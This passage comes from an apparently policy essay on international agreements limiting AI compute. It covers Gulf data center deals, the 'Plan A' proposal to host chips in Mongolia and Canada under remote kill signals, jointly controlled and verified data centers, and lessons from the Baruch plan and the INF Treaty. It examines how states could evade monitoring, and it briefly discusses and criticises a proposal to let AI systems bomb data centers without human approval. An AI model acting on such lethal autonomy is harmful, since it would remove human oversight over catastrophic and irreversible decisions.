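The largest of these deals came two days later in Abu Dhabi. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads the consortium building it with American partners. If the whole campus were as densely filled as the Stargate site in Abilene, it would hold about 4.25 million H100-equivalents, and anyone able to use all of them together could finish the dangerous run in 69 days.

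Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. If these were Blackwell chips, that would be more than a million H100-equivalents a year, about as many as all Chinese owners had at the end of 2025. The first approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 GB300s (roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents) each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

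The security conditions deal mainly with diversion to China and unauthorized customers. The UAE promised to bring its security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, and the two governments agreed to check who used the campus. G42 and Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements to get their chips. The UAE also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, so that growth in the Gulf would not displace American capacity.

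The United States loosened its export controls on the UAE in July 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, no longer need licenses for AI chips. The Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks.

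Basing a treaty on hosting is risky because a country's access to chips can depend on wars, investments and personal connections, and a rival has no reason to trust limits that the owner can relax for its friends. Dropping licenses may also make the chips harder to count, because officials no longer review each sale in advance.

In December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the campus's first two buildings were complete. Their 200 megawatts of capacity is 4 percent of the planned total and enough for about 170,000 H100-equivalents, which would need almost five years for the dangerous run. The Saudi projects also depend on NVIDIA. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes both countries' plans as a huge bet on the company that turmoil there could now upset.

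### What would have to change for parity

In the Gulf, the United States and its companies have most of the power over the chips and China has none. From Beijing's point of view, the campus is just more American compute. If State A had 10 million chips at home and added 4.25 million in a friendly host country, its breakout would take 21 days instead of 29.

If State A instead moves 4.25 million of its existing chips abroad and cannot use them in a breakout, it has 5.75 million left at home and needs 51 days to break out. Moving another gigawatt's worth, about 850,000 chips, would bring its margin to zero. Placing chips abroad therefore helps achieve parity only if they replace chips at home.

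State B must also be able to shut down the hosted chips, or trust a host that can. It would want inspectors at the site and some assurance that State A's troops could not get there first. The UAE would be a poor choice in this last respect because American forces already use an air base near Abu Dhabi. A suitable host would be a country that neither state could easily pressure, or where State A would be at a clear military disadvantage.

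### Mongolia and Canada

Plan A uses the second kind of host. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought explains that the chips in Mongolia would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and those in Canada would need messages from the United States. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own data centers as it withdrew, then rely on its stored reserve.

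The sites are near the rival so that the owner would be unable to defend them. American staff in Mongolia would have little reason to fight for a data center that China could easily overrun, and destroying it would keep China from using it. Neither side would have to bomb anything. If the site were far from China, the United States might try to hold it, which could start a war. China might also decide that an attack was too risky and leave the chips running.

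This logic is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on several things going right in a very short time.

### Who would destroy the chips?

A state that is breaking out wants to keep its chips running, so it won't destroy them until it is about to lose them. The rival has to act first, by withholding the messages or threatening the site. With a hundred times its original stock, State A could finish the dangerous run in seven hours, which is short enough to repeat it about 24 times before a seven-day license expired. To prevent that, the messages would have to expire within an hour or so, but then an hour-long network failure could shut down AI services that much of the economy relied on.

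Forethought worries that a cheating state could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips. The state could also copy its model weights and new algorithms elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centers, and start the next race with a large lead.

Forethought's greatest concern is that the rival might choose not to act against a country that cheats. In nuclear deterrence, each government holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. In Plan A, the same fear could protect the cheating country, because if China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own. Plan A would also make factories and robots vulnerable, so that a country that cheated could not quickly rebuild. According to Forethought, enforcing the deal could therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy. NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and the pressure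 against destruction on this scale would be far greater.

As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a mistake would be catastrophic, and violations might be hard to recognize. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. It also warns that a government could use the threat for other purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

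The same critic objects that, short of destruction, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes except leaders bargaining and threatening each other. One of the scenario's authors replied that the project had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation. The "continue" messages could supply some of the missing structure. If China withheld them for a day while inspectors investigated, the halt would be expensive but reversible, and both leaders would have time to think. The treaty would need to specify when a state could withhold the messages; otherwise, either side could use short shutdowns to win trade disputes.

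### Capturing the chips intact

Suppose State A has 990 million chips near State B, which has a reserve of 1 million. State B needs about 4.9 million chips to break out within 60 days, so it would have to capture 3.9 million in working order. To prevent this, State A would have to destroy more than 99.6 percent of its chips, perhaps while State B's troops were approaching. Staff might hesitate, and State B might jam the demolition signal or raid the site before anyone realized that the deal was over.

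Locks would help if captured chips needed codes from both the owner and the rival. A lock that needed only China's codes would not stop the Chinese army from using American chips. Even if both codes were required, State B's engineers would have plenty of time to work on the captured hardware, and nobody could count on inspectors to stop them after the deal broke down.

The owner might also try to hold the site by force. Forethought imagines a cheating state disrupting its rival's military and flying in troops to defend its own data centers. It suggests banning the owner's forces from the host country and the surrounding area. Mongolia would suit such a ban because it is far from American bases and its constitution generally forbids foreign troops.

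The arrangement becomes harder to manage with a third power. Forethought expects that if Europe caught up with the United States and China, some European data centers would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might instead break out together with Europe.

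In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that deliberate vulnerability would keep the peace. Exposed data centers could lead to a surprise attack, an attempted seizure or a false alarm. The objection is strongest in a crisis, when each government would have to decide whether the other was about to act and whether it would lose the chance to respond if it waited.

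### Reserves that stay in proportion

Even if both sides destroyed everything they had promised to, the outcome might not be safe. If State A still had 10 million chips in reserve and State B had 1 million, State A could again break out in 29 days. The reserves would have to be smaller than the original stocks. With 4.9 million chips for State A and 490,000 for State B, State A would need 60 days and State B almost 600. State A could then no longer break out successfully, but it would still have ten times as many chips as State B, as it did before the deal.

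Cheating can easily undermine small reserves. Suppose State A has 990 million new chips and State B has 99 million, and each secretly diverts about 5.4 million, or half a percent of the combined total. The AI Futures Project thinks a competent covert project could divert that share of world compute. State A's breakout would then take 28 days and State B's about 49, so either could finish before a 60-day response. To do this, State B would have to hide more than 5 percent of its own new chips, compared with about half a percent for State A.

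After the deal ended, China would also keep the algorithms that Plan A had made public and probably much of the new chip technology, as Forethought points out. If research during the deal reduced the compute needed for a dangerous system tenfold, State A could build one from its smaller reserve in six days and State B in 60 days. Negotiators would have to keep cutting the reserves as algorithms improved, or both states could break out soon after the deal ended.

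Governments could add less dangerous things to the reserves, such as models trained by slower, safer methods, along with chips with one model's weights built into their circuits. These chips could keep useful services running after a collapse but could not train a new system.

### Why a host might agree or refuse

Hosting chips can benefit a country, as the Gulf shows. The UAE hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reports that the July rule should speed up the country's energy, space and infrastructure projects as well as AI. Plan A offers similar rewards. Astral Codex Ten explains that other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create. The post calls this a nice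 gesture and not strictly necessary, because other countries could do little with AI on their own. But Plan A needs Mongolia and Canada, or substitutes in similarly exposed places, to host the new data centers.

Friedman argues that Plan A treats the two countries as convenient locations and overlooks that they are sovereign. They would bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and their share of the profits. They could also demand more later, once the data centers were running and expensive to move.

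Canadian politics could be a serious obstacle. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the commentator Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz thinks this would not be an especially hard problem if the economics worked. That may be true, but in June 2026 Canada's government made control over AI under Canadian laws and values a national priority, according to the NATO Association of Canada's *Beyond the AI Boom*. BetaKit's *Canada hopes to build a sovereign cloud to counter US dominance* reports that the country's AI minister has called digital sovereignty "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time".

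That sovereignty includes the power to keep computers running. Michel Richer, the president of Bell AI, told the National Post that no one outside Canada should be able to stop Canadian systems from operating, according to Unpublished's *The federal government is getting into AI data centres*. Plan A would let Washington stop the Chinese chips in Canada from operating. Canada could accept this more easily if its hospitals, banks and government ran on separate machines, but it would then get less use out of the data centers it hosts.

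Mongolia might welcome American investment, since it has long sought ties with distant countries to balance its two powerful neighbors. Electricity would be the first problem. Even if chips became ten times as efficient as today's, 990 million H100-equivalents would need about 100 gigawatts, while Mongolia's peak demand is less than 2 gigawatts. Mongolia already imports some of its power from Russia and China. An owner would have to build an electricity system many times larger than the country's own or buy power from the rival, which would give the rival another way to shut down the chips.

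Delays would also be costly for the owner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center one year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than the cost of a doubled electricity price. If costs were similar in Mongolia, a year's delay to 100 gigawatts would cost more than $500 billion. The United States and the UAE lead Carnegie's ranking of places to build, largely because projects there move fastest. A treaty that chose hosts for their military exposure would give up much of that speed.

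Hosting would also endanger citizens who live near the data centers. If the owner failed to destroy its data centers, the rival might do so with missiles or troops. Even a distant war can make a host less appealing. Carnegie estimates that the UAE would fall to fourth place if fighting in the Middle East delayed its projects by a year and a half.

Hosts would probably ask for a share of the compute, but this could give another state the ability to break out. If Mongolia received 5 percent of 990 million chips and could use them freely, it could finish the dangerous run in six days. Negotiators could instead offer hosts access to finished AI models, or chips without the fast networking that large training runs need. They could also offer money and security guarantees, though the United States would have trouble promising to defend a country it had chosen because China could overrun it.

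## Facilities under joint control

A facility under joint control operates only while two or more parties consent. If State A starts a forbidden run, a joint controller can stop it, whereas an inspector can only report it. Plan A's "continue" messages are a limited form of joint control, because China could switch off the American chips in Mongolia but would have no say in which jobs they ran. Other arrangements would let the rival refuse a job before it started.

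A state that can stop a run itself can respond to a breakout faster. In the earlier breakdown of a monitored response, other states took five days to notice and confirm a breakout, 12 to agree on what to do and three to stop it. If State B could withdraw its consent as soon as it confirmed the breakout, the response would take five days instead of 20, and State A's margin would rise from +9 days to +24. But this only helps if the chips stay stopped. As with expiring licenses, State A might eventually break the locks, so other governments would still have to intervene before it did.

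### Three ways to share control

| Form | Who owns the chips | Who can start a large run | What one state can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | Their present owners | The owner, once both governments approve | Block any large run |
| Consortium | The members together | The members, under their voting rule | Depends on its share of the votes |
| International body | The body | The body's managers, under its charter | Seize the chips on its own territory |

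Two-party approval would disrupt the industry least, but it could create a lot of paperwork. If State A used all its chips for runs of 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 1,250 approvals a year. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the dangerous amount, would cut that to about 125. The rule would have to count all the training a model had received, or State A could build a forbidden model through a series of smaller runs that needed no approval.

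In a consortium, states pool their chips and share the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) concludes that states could verify such a project today, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing shared resources. The precedents it cites include the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. In the strictest version, the joint project would be the only place where anyone could develop AI that might endanger humanity.

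Votes would be harder to settle than ownership. To bring its margin to zero, State A would have to put 5.1 million chips into the consortium. If State B put in half a million and votes followed contributions, State A would have 91 percent of the votes and could approve anything on its own. If votes were equal, State A would contribute about ten times as many chips as State B for the same influence.

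It also matters which states join a joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a consortium of the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. Until then, State B would face a single project that combines its rival's chips with those of its rival's allies.

### A data center that both sides can trust

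State B cannot sensibly approve a run without knowing what it is, and State A will not hand over its algorithms and data. To address this, Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third country or an international institution would operate it, and both sides would inspect and monitor it. Nothing would normally enter or leave without both sides' consent.

The neutral center's main job would be to check work done at other data centers. As State A's own data centers ran, they would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that act as fingerprints of the data. State B could keep them but learn nothing from them. Later, State A would send the actual data to the neutral center in encrypted form. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, so State A could not replace incriminating records with harmless ones. They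 would then run State B's tests on the data without showing the tests to State A or the data to State B. Finally, they would report whether State A had followed the rules and delete everything else.

The center could be fairly small. Repeating 0.1 percent of the work done on State A's 10 million chips would take about 10,000 chips. If a tenth of State A's recorded work belonged to a forbidden run, 50 random samples would have a better than 99 percent chance of including some of it. The tests would still have to detect the forbidden work, and methods for testing AI models and training data are immature.

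State A's data centers could produce the fingerprints in two ways. The first is confidential computing, a feature of recent NVIDIA chips that hides data even from the machine's operator and can prove which code the chip is running. It is available now, but Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The second is to install special network equipment that fingerprints all the traffic passing through it. This relies on mature technology, but nobody knows how much it would cost at scale. If the data centers used both methods, State A would have to defeat two independent systems to cheat.

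Both sides also need to trust the hardware, and an advanced chip is too complex to check fully after it is made. When the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, for example, Pakistan feared that the technology might let Washington disable them. Harack and colleagues would therefore rely on simpler devices around the AI chips, made with older processes that both sides could inspect or even carry out together. Inspectors would check the building and its wiring, then leave cameras and other sensors to detect tampering. The designs could be public, with cash prizes for anyone who found a flaw.

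To protect secrets, each side could review the other's code before it ran. Either side could also wipe or destroy the center's memory if it feared an attack. If the automatic tests gave an unclear result, a human assessor could examine the data inside the center and report only a yes or no. Assessors would remember what they saw, so in extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years.

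The same methods could give both states control over a finished model. State A's data center would encrypt the model with one key from each side, and State B would release its key only after the model passed. After months of training, State A would be unable to use the model without State B's agreement.

Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules about data center computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. The largest obstacle is security, because no publicly known method reliably protects such a center against the most capable states. Their scheme also cannot, by itself, verify jobs that use outside tools such as the internet, which is a serious gap now that AI agents routinely use them.

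In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States begin building the technology. It proposed a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, partly led by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center". The aim is to show that a data center's computations can be verified while it runs advanced AI at an acceptable cost. The Institute expects this to take a series of pilots, with American intelligence agencies trying to defeat each design.

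Cheaper experiments would come first. In one proposed contest, teams would run AI on clusters of less than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and make mock agreements about how to use them. Prizes would go to teams that cheated undetected and to teams that caught others cheating. The contest would be a good test of verification, which barely 50 people in the world work on, but not of joint control, because no rival government would have the power to stop the chips. The Institute for Progress is also not aiming for parity, since it wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead.

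### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* proposed giving most of the technology to an international body. It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who led the board that wrote it, and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee had appointed the board. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member of the board.

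The board concluded that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons while rival nations ran the dangerous plants. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and the plants that turned it into bomb material. Nations could still run safer reactors and do most research under license. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess why it was built.

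The board did not expect the Authority to defend its plants successfully, because a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. So it proposed spreading the plants among nations. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and would not fall behind.

Suppose an international body held all 11 million chips in the example. If it put half in each state, either could seize its share and finish the dangerous run in 53 days. Neither would have an advantage, but both could break out before a response that took 60 days. If it put a million chips in each of 11 countries, five hosts would have to conspire to finish within 60 days. The board mainly wanted to keep the countries equal after a seizure, but an AI agreement would also need to keep each country's share small.

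The board also wanted to keep stocks of bomb material as small as possible. In a joint AI project, the closest equivalent is a set of saved model weights. If State A stole the weights when a 10^28 FLOP run was 80 percent complete, it could finish the run in 12 days with 4.9 million chips of its own. Requiring keys from both states to decrypt the weights would reduce this danger.

### Who would move first?

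President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The board had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union.

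The board had also left the order of the transition to negotiators, warning that the order might decide whether countries accepted the plan. Under Baruch's offer, reproduced in a cable by the Australian foreign minister, Evatt (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after the control system was working and punishments were in place. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American stockpile would shrink in stages, each following a further step in international control. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban the bomb first and discuss how to check compliance afterward.

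Each side was asking the other to take the first risk: the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and the United States would have had to give up its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The United States was also rapidly demobilizing its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe. On December 30, 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

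A different order of steps might not have saved the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin approved a proposal in November for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. On paper, this was less rigid than the Soviet position in June, but the bodies would have sat within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Stalin had also started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The failure is weak evidence against joint control between governments that both want it, but it shows that a dispute over the order of steps can easily hide a lack of interest in joint control.

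The order in which State A and State B act would still be a problem. Suppose State A moves 5.1 million chips into joint facilities in equal monthly batches. Halfway through, it could still break out in 39 days, so State B would have gained only ten of the 31 days it needs. If State B had opened all its data centers at the start, it would have given up its secrecy long before it was safe. State A could make its first transfers the largest, while State B opened its data centers in step with them.

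### Vetoes and deadlock

A veto can help or hinder a violator, depending on what happens when the parties disagree. In the Security Council, deadlock would have protected a violator from punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for that reason, though Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* pointed out that a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment anyway. When a run needs both parties' approval, deadlock stops the run, so State B needs no vote to punish State A, as long as the locks hold.

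That protects State B but could be very expensive for State A. If owners spread the $31,000 cost of each chip over four years, leaving 5.1 million idle would cost them about $108 million a day, before counting lost business. State B, with fewer chips at stake, could afford to wait longer.

Adding more parties could make deadlock more likely. Harack and colleagues describe licensing systems in which several parties hold digital keys. If every key is necessary, every holder has a veto, and destroying one key could stop all future licenses. Suppose there are five holders, each independently willing and able to sign 95 percent of the time. All five would sign only 77 percent of the time, while at least three would sign 99.9 percent of the time. But if three keys were enough, State A and two allied key holders could approve a run that State B considered dangerous. The treaty could require both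 states' keys for large training runs and any three of the five for everyday services. The chips would need a way to enforce this difference, such as slow networking that made large training runs impractical.

Plan A describes monitoring in detail but leaves joint decisions to bargaining between leaders. In a 2031 episode of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. Xi eventually agrees to a ban that covers both countries. More generally, practices are banned if most nations think they are unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was designed to do. It adds that probably no procedure would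 suit both governments, since neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

Two-party approval doesn't need a deciding vote, because a run that lacks approval does not start. However, this favors whichever government wants AI to develop more slowly. If State B were behind, it could refuse every application to keep State A from advancing while it caught up. As a compromise, the states could automatically approve any run that passed tests they had agreed on in advance, and require explicit consent for everything else. The neutral data center could carry out the tests. The governments would still argue over what to test, but they could do so before either had billions of dollars at stake.

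### A controller that could break out

An international body with all 11 million chips could finish the dangerous run in 27 days, faster than State A could today. Its managers, or a group of members that had captured it, would already have the staff and machines to do it. Spreading the chips among 11 hosts would help only if each host would notice that something was wrong and could shut down its own site.

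Lilienthal's board also worried about concentrated power. It wanted the United Nations to oversee the Authority, staff from many countries to run it, and nations to keep control of every activity that was not dangerous. The last safeguard is harder to apply to AI, because the same chips can do safe and dangerous work.

The neutral data center proposed by Harack and colleagues would concentrate much less power. State A would keep its own chips, and anyone who seized the center's 10,000 chips would need 80 years for the dangerous run. Several centers in different countries would also keep any one host from using a shutdown as leverage. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which applies the lessons of 1946 to AI, similarly suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The drawback is that State A could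 seize its own chips, which would remain on its territory.

### What the trailing state would learn

Joint control could also teach State B how to build a better system. Lilienthal's board accepted a similar disadvantage for the United States. It expected the American position to change profoundly within five to 20 years anyway, and argued that sharing theory would not give other countries plants or practical experience. This second argument is weaker for AI because State B already has a million chips. If it learned methods that cut the required compute fivefold, its breakout time would fall from 293 days to 59, just short enough to beat a 60-day response.

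The risk depends on the form of joint control. With two-party approval through a neutral data center, State B might learn little more than whether each run had passed. In a consortium, its engineers would work alongside State A's and could take home what they learned. In return, State A could reasonably ask State B to put most of its own chips into the consortium. If State B kept only 200,000 chips outside, it would need 293 days to break out on its own, even with the better methods.

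## Why a leading state might accept tighter limits

Most measures that protect State B require State A to give up more than State B. State A must give up 5.1 million chips to bring its margin to zero, while State B gives up none. Scher and colleagues admit that even their draft, which would let State A keep its chips, "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also expect it to sacrifice some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. A government less sure of that would need other reasons, and there are several.

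### Buying the rival's signature

State B may refuse to sign a deal that fixes its inferiority. If State A values the deal more than its surplus chips, it should then be willing to give them up. But it also has to judge how much the offer would improve the chance of a deal. Let V be the value of the deal to State A and S the value of the surplus chips. State B signs with probability q0 if State A offers no cut and q1 if it does. State A loses the chips only if State B signs, so the offer is worthwhile if:

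(q1 − q0) × V > q1 × S

Suppose S is $160 billion, the 2025 price of 5.1 million chips, and the offer raises the chance of a deal from 20 to 60 percent. To justify the offer, the deal has to be worth more than $240 billion to State A. If the chance that State B would sign without the offer were 50 percent instead of 20, the deal would have to be worth more than $960 billion.

The main objection is that State B may be bluffing. Without a deal, it stays behind a rival that could break out in 29 days, so it might prefer even an unequal deal to none. It has good reason to hide this, and State A cannot find out without risking the talks. State A could start with a smaller offer, but State B would wait if it expected a better one to follow. But a state that signs only because it is weak may leave once it is stronger, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty. State A might therefore make the cut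 to get a deal that lasts, even if State B would sign without one.

### Selling a lead before it shrinks

If State A is going to lose its lead anyway, it should trade the lead for concessions while State B is still willing to make them. This argument assumes that the lead is shrinking and that State B will keep its commitments after it catches up.

The evidence that the American lead is shrinking is mixed. The American share of new computing capacity rose in the first half of 2026, so the lead in chips seems to be growing. The lead in models may be less secure. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and thinks they could also overtake the United States in AI testing and safety.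 But *America First*, an essay on slowing AI, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down without China. If it could, it would have less need to bargain with China.

State A would soon lose a bargaining advantage even if it always had ten times as many chips as State B. At present, only State A can finish a forbidden system before others can respond. If both stocks grew 3.3-fold a year, it would take State B about 16 months to reach the 4.9 million chips it needs to do the same. If better algorithms also cut the required compute threefold a year, State B would gain that ability after about eight months. State A would still finish first, but once State B could make the same threat, it would have less reason to offer concessions in return for State A's promise of restraint.

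State B can make the same calculation and may prefer to wait. If it signs early, it will be tempted to reopen the terms when its position improves. State A should therefore ask for concessions that State B makes immediately, such as access for inspectors, instead of promises about what State B will do once it is strong.

### Capacity that nobody could use safely

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, building one first could be a disaster for the builder too. Being able to build one in 29 days instead of 60 would then be worth very little. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to control AI are short of time, not chips, energy or money. On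 this view, accepting tighter limits would let State A trade excess chips for time it badly needs.

But a government could accept the 10 percent estimate and still want to build the system. With a 90 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it would take the gamble if it valued winning at more than a ninth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. It would be even more willing if it expected its rival to build the system anyway, because it would then face a risk of catastrophe whether it took part or not. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, opposes an AI race but attributes its appeal to the fear that the loser could face annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. An agreement that reliably stopped both states would remove this fear, though State A would have to trust the agreement.

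A cautious government might also want a lead so that it could slow down for safety tests without falling behind. If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it would not leave much time for testing. The argument from shared danger also has a more basic limitation. It supports cutting both states' capacity, and it justifies a larger cut for State A only because State A has more to cut. It applies to the ability to train dangerous systems, not to chips that serve customers.

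### Payment in another currency

In return for State A's cut, State B could offer something other than chips, most obviously deeper inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff at AI laboratories and data centers could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

Suppose State B might have 2 million hidden chips on top of its declared million, and that other countries would need 120 days to stop it. Its breakout would take 98 days, so its margin would be −22 days. If inspectors cut the response time to 60 days, the margin would rise to +38 days. State A could not get this protection by keeping more chips of its own, because those chips would not slow State B's breakout.

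State B could also accept limits where it is ahead. If State B could restart its chip plants more easily after a production freeze, as China might, State A could ask for a cap on those plants' capacity in return for its own cut.

Such concessions are difficult to compare with chips, and some are easy to withdraw. State B could expel the inspectors after State A had destroyed its surplus. State B would probably also demand the same access in return, and State A may have more valuable secrets to protect. Counting only the extra days therefore overstates how much inspection is worth to State A as a concession.

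### What the surplus chips are worth

The case against a larger cut starts with the chips' civilian value. CoreWeave's revenue averaged roughly $14,000 per chip in 2025. At that rate, State A's 5.1 million surplus chips would earn about $70 billion a year. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because many of CoreWeave's chips are faster than an H100. The loss would still be large, and revenue leaves out the value that customers get beyond what they pay.

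State A's surplus chips also protect it if State B cheats. Suppose State B secretly starts the 98-day run, and State A discovers it on day 30 and begins its own. State A would finish on day 59 with 10 million chips or on day 90 with 4.9 million, in both cases before State B. With 3.25 million, the most that the 30-day floor allows, it would finish on day 120, three weeks after State B. A cut to 4.9 million therefore preserves some of the protection, though using it would leave the world with two forbidden systems. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so negotiators are likely to value this protection highly.

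State A may also worry about countries outside the deal. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers the objection that cautious countries will not give up an advantage if reckless ones could then overtake them. It answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip plants and cloud access could keep outsiders from catching up, and that countries that refused to join would face trade restrictions. This answer is plausible while so few companies can make AI chips, but would become less so if chipmaking spread or algorithms needed fewer chips.

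Finally, State B might accept the cut, treat 4.9 million chips as the new starting point and ask for further cuts. Soviet leaders saw some of their concessions treated this way in the 1980s.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had far more of these missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), it destroyed 1,846 (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), while the United States destroyed 846 (677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range).

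In return, the Soviet Union got rid of the American missiles it feared most. It had begun deploying SS-20 missiles in the 1970s, but its lead made it less safe because NATO responded by placing cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. The Pershings could reach Moscow in about five minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who signed the treaty, said in *Q&A* (Lifflander, 2012) that this was "like holding a gun to our head" and that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake.

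The missiles also had little military use. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes studies from 1968 and 1972 by a Soviet General Staff think tank. War plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometers a day, but the studies found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 and that most would die of radiation poisoning. At a Politburo meeting in February 1987, Gorbachev said there would be no war with Britain or France and that removing the medium-range missiles would change nothing. Yegor Ligachev, another member, said that Soviet defense would be no weaker without them, according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev also thought the arms race was ruining the economy.

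This is good evidence that a leading state will give up more weapons than its rival if it thinks the surplus is useless or dangerous. AI chips are a harder case because they earn money, whereas SS-20 missiles only cost money to maintain.

The talks also show how a rival can accept concessions without giving any in return. Gorbachev had tied the missiles to cuts in long-range weapons and limits on American missile defense, but he dropped the link at that February meeting. In April, US Secretary of State George Shultz pressed him to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile with a tested range of only 400 kilometers. Gorbachev agreed, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of them. Savranskaya and Blanton report that he kept his top military negotiator, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, out of the discussion because Akhromeyev opposed the concession. The defense minister called it a "state crime," and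 Gorbachev soon used a West German amateur pilot's landing in central Moscow as an excuse to remove him. Gorbachev hoped these concessions would lead to a treaty halving long-range weapons before President Reagan left office, but the two countries did not sign a treaty on those weapons until 1991.

An American president would find it much harder to overrule opponents this way, especially if they included the companies that own the chips and enough senators to block a treaty.

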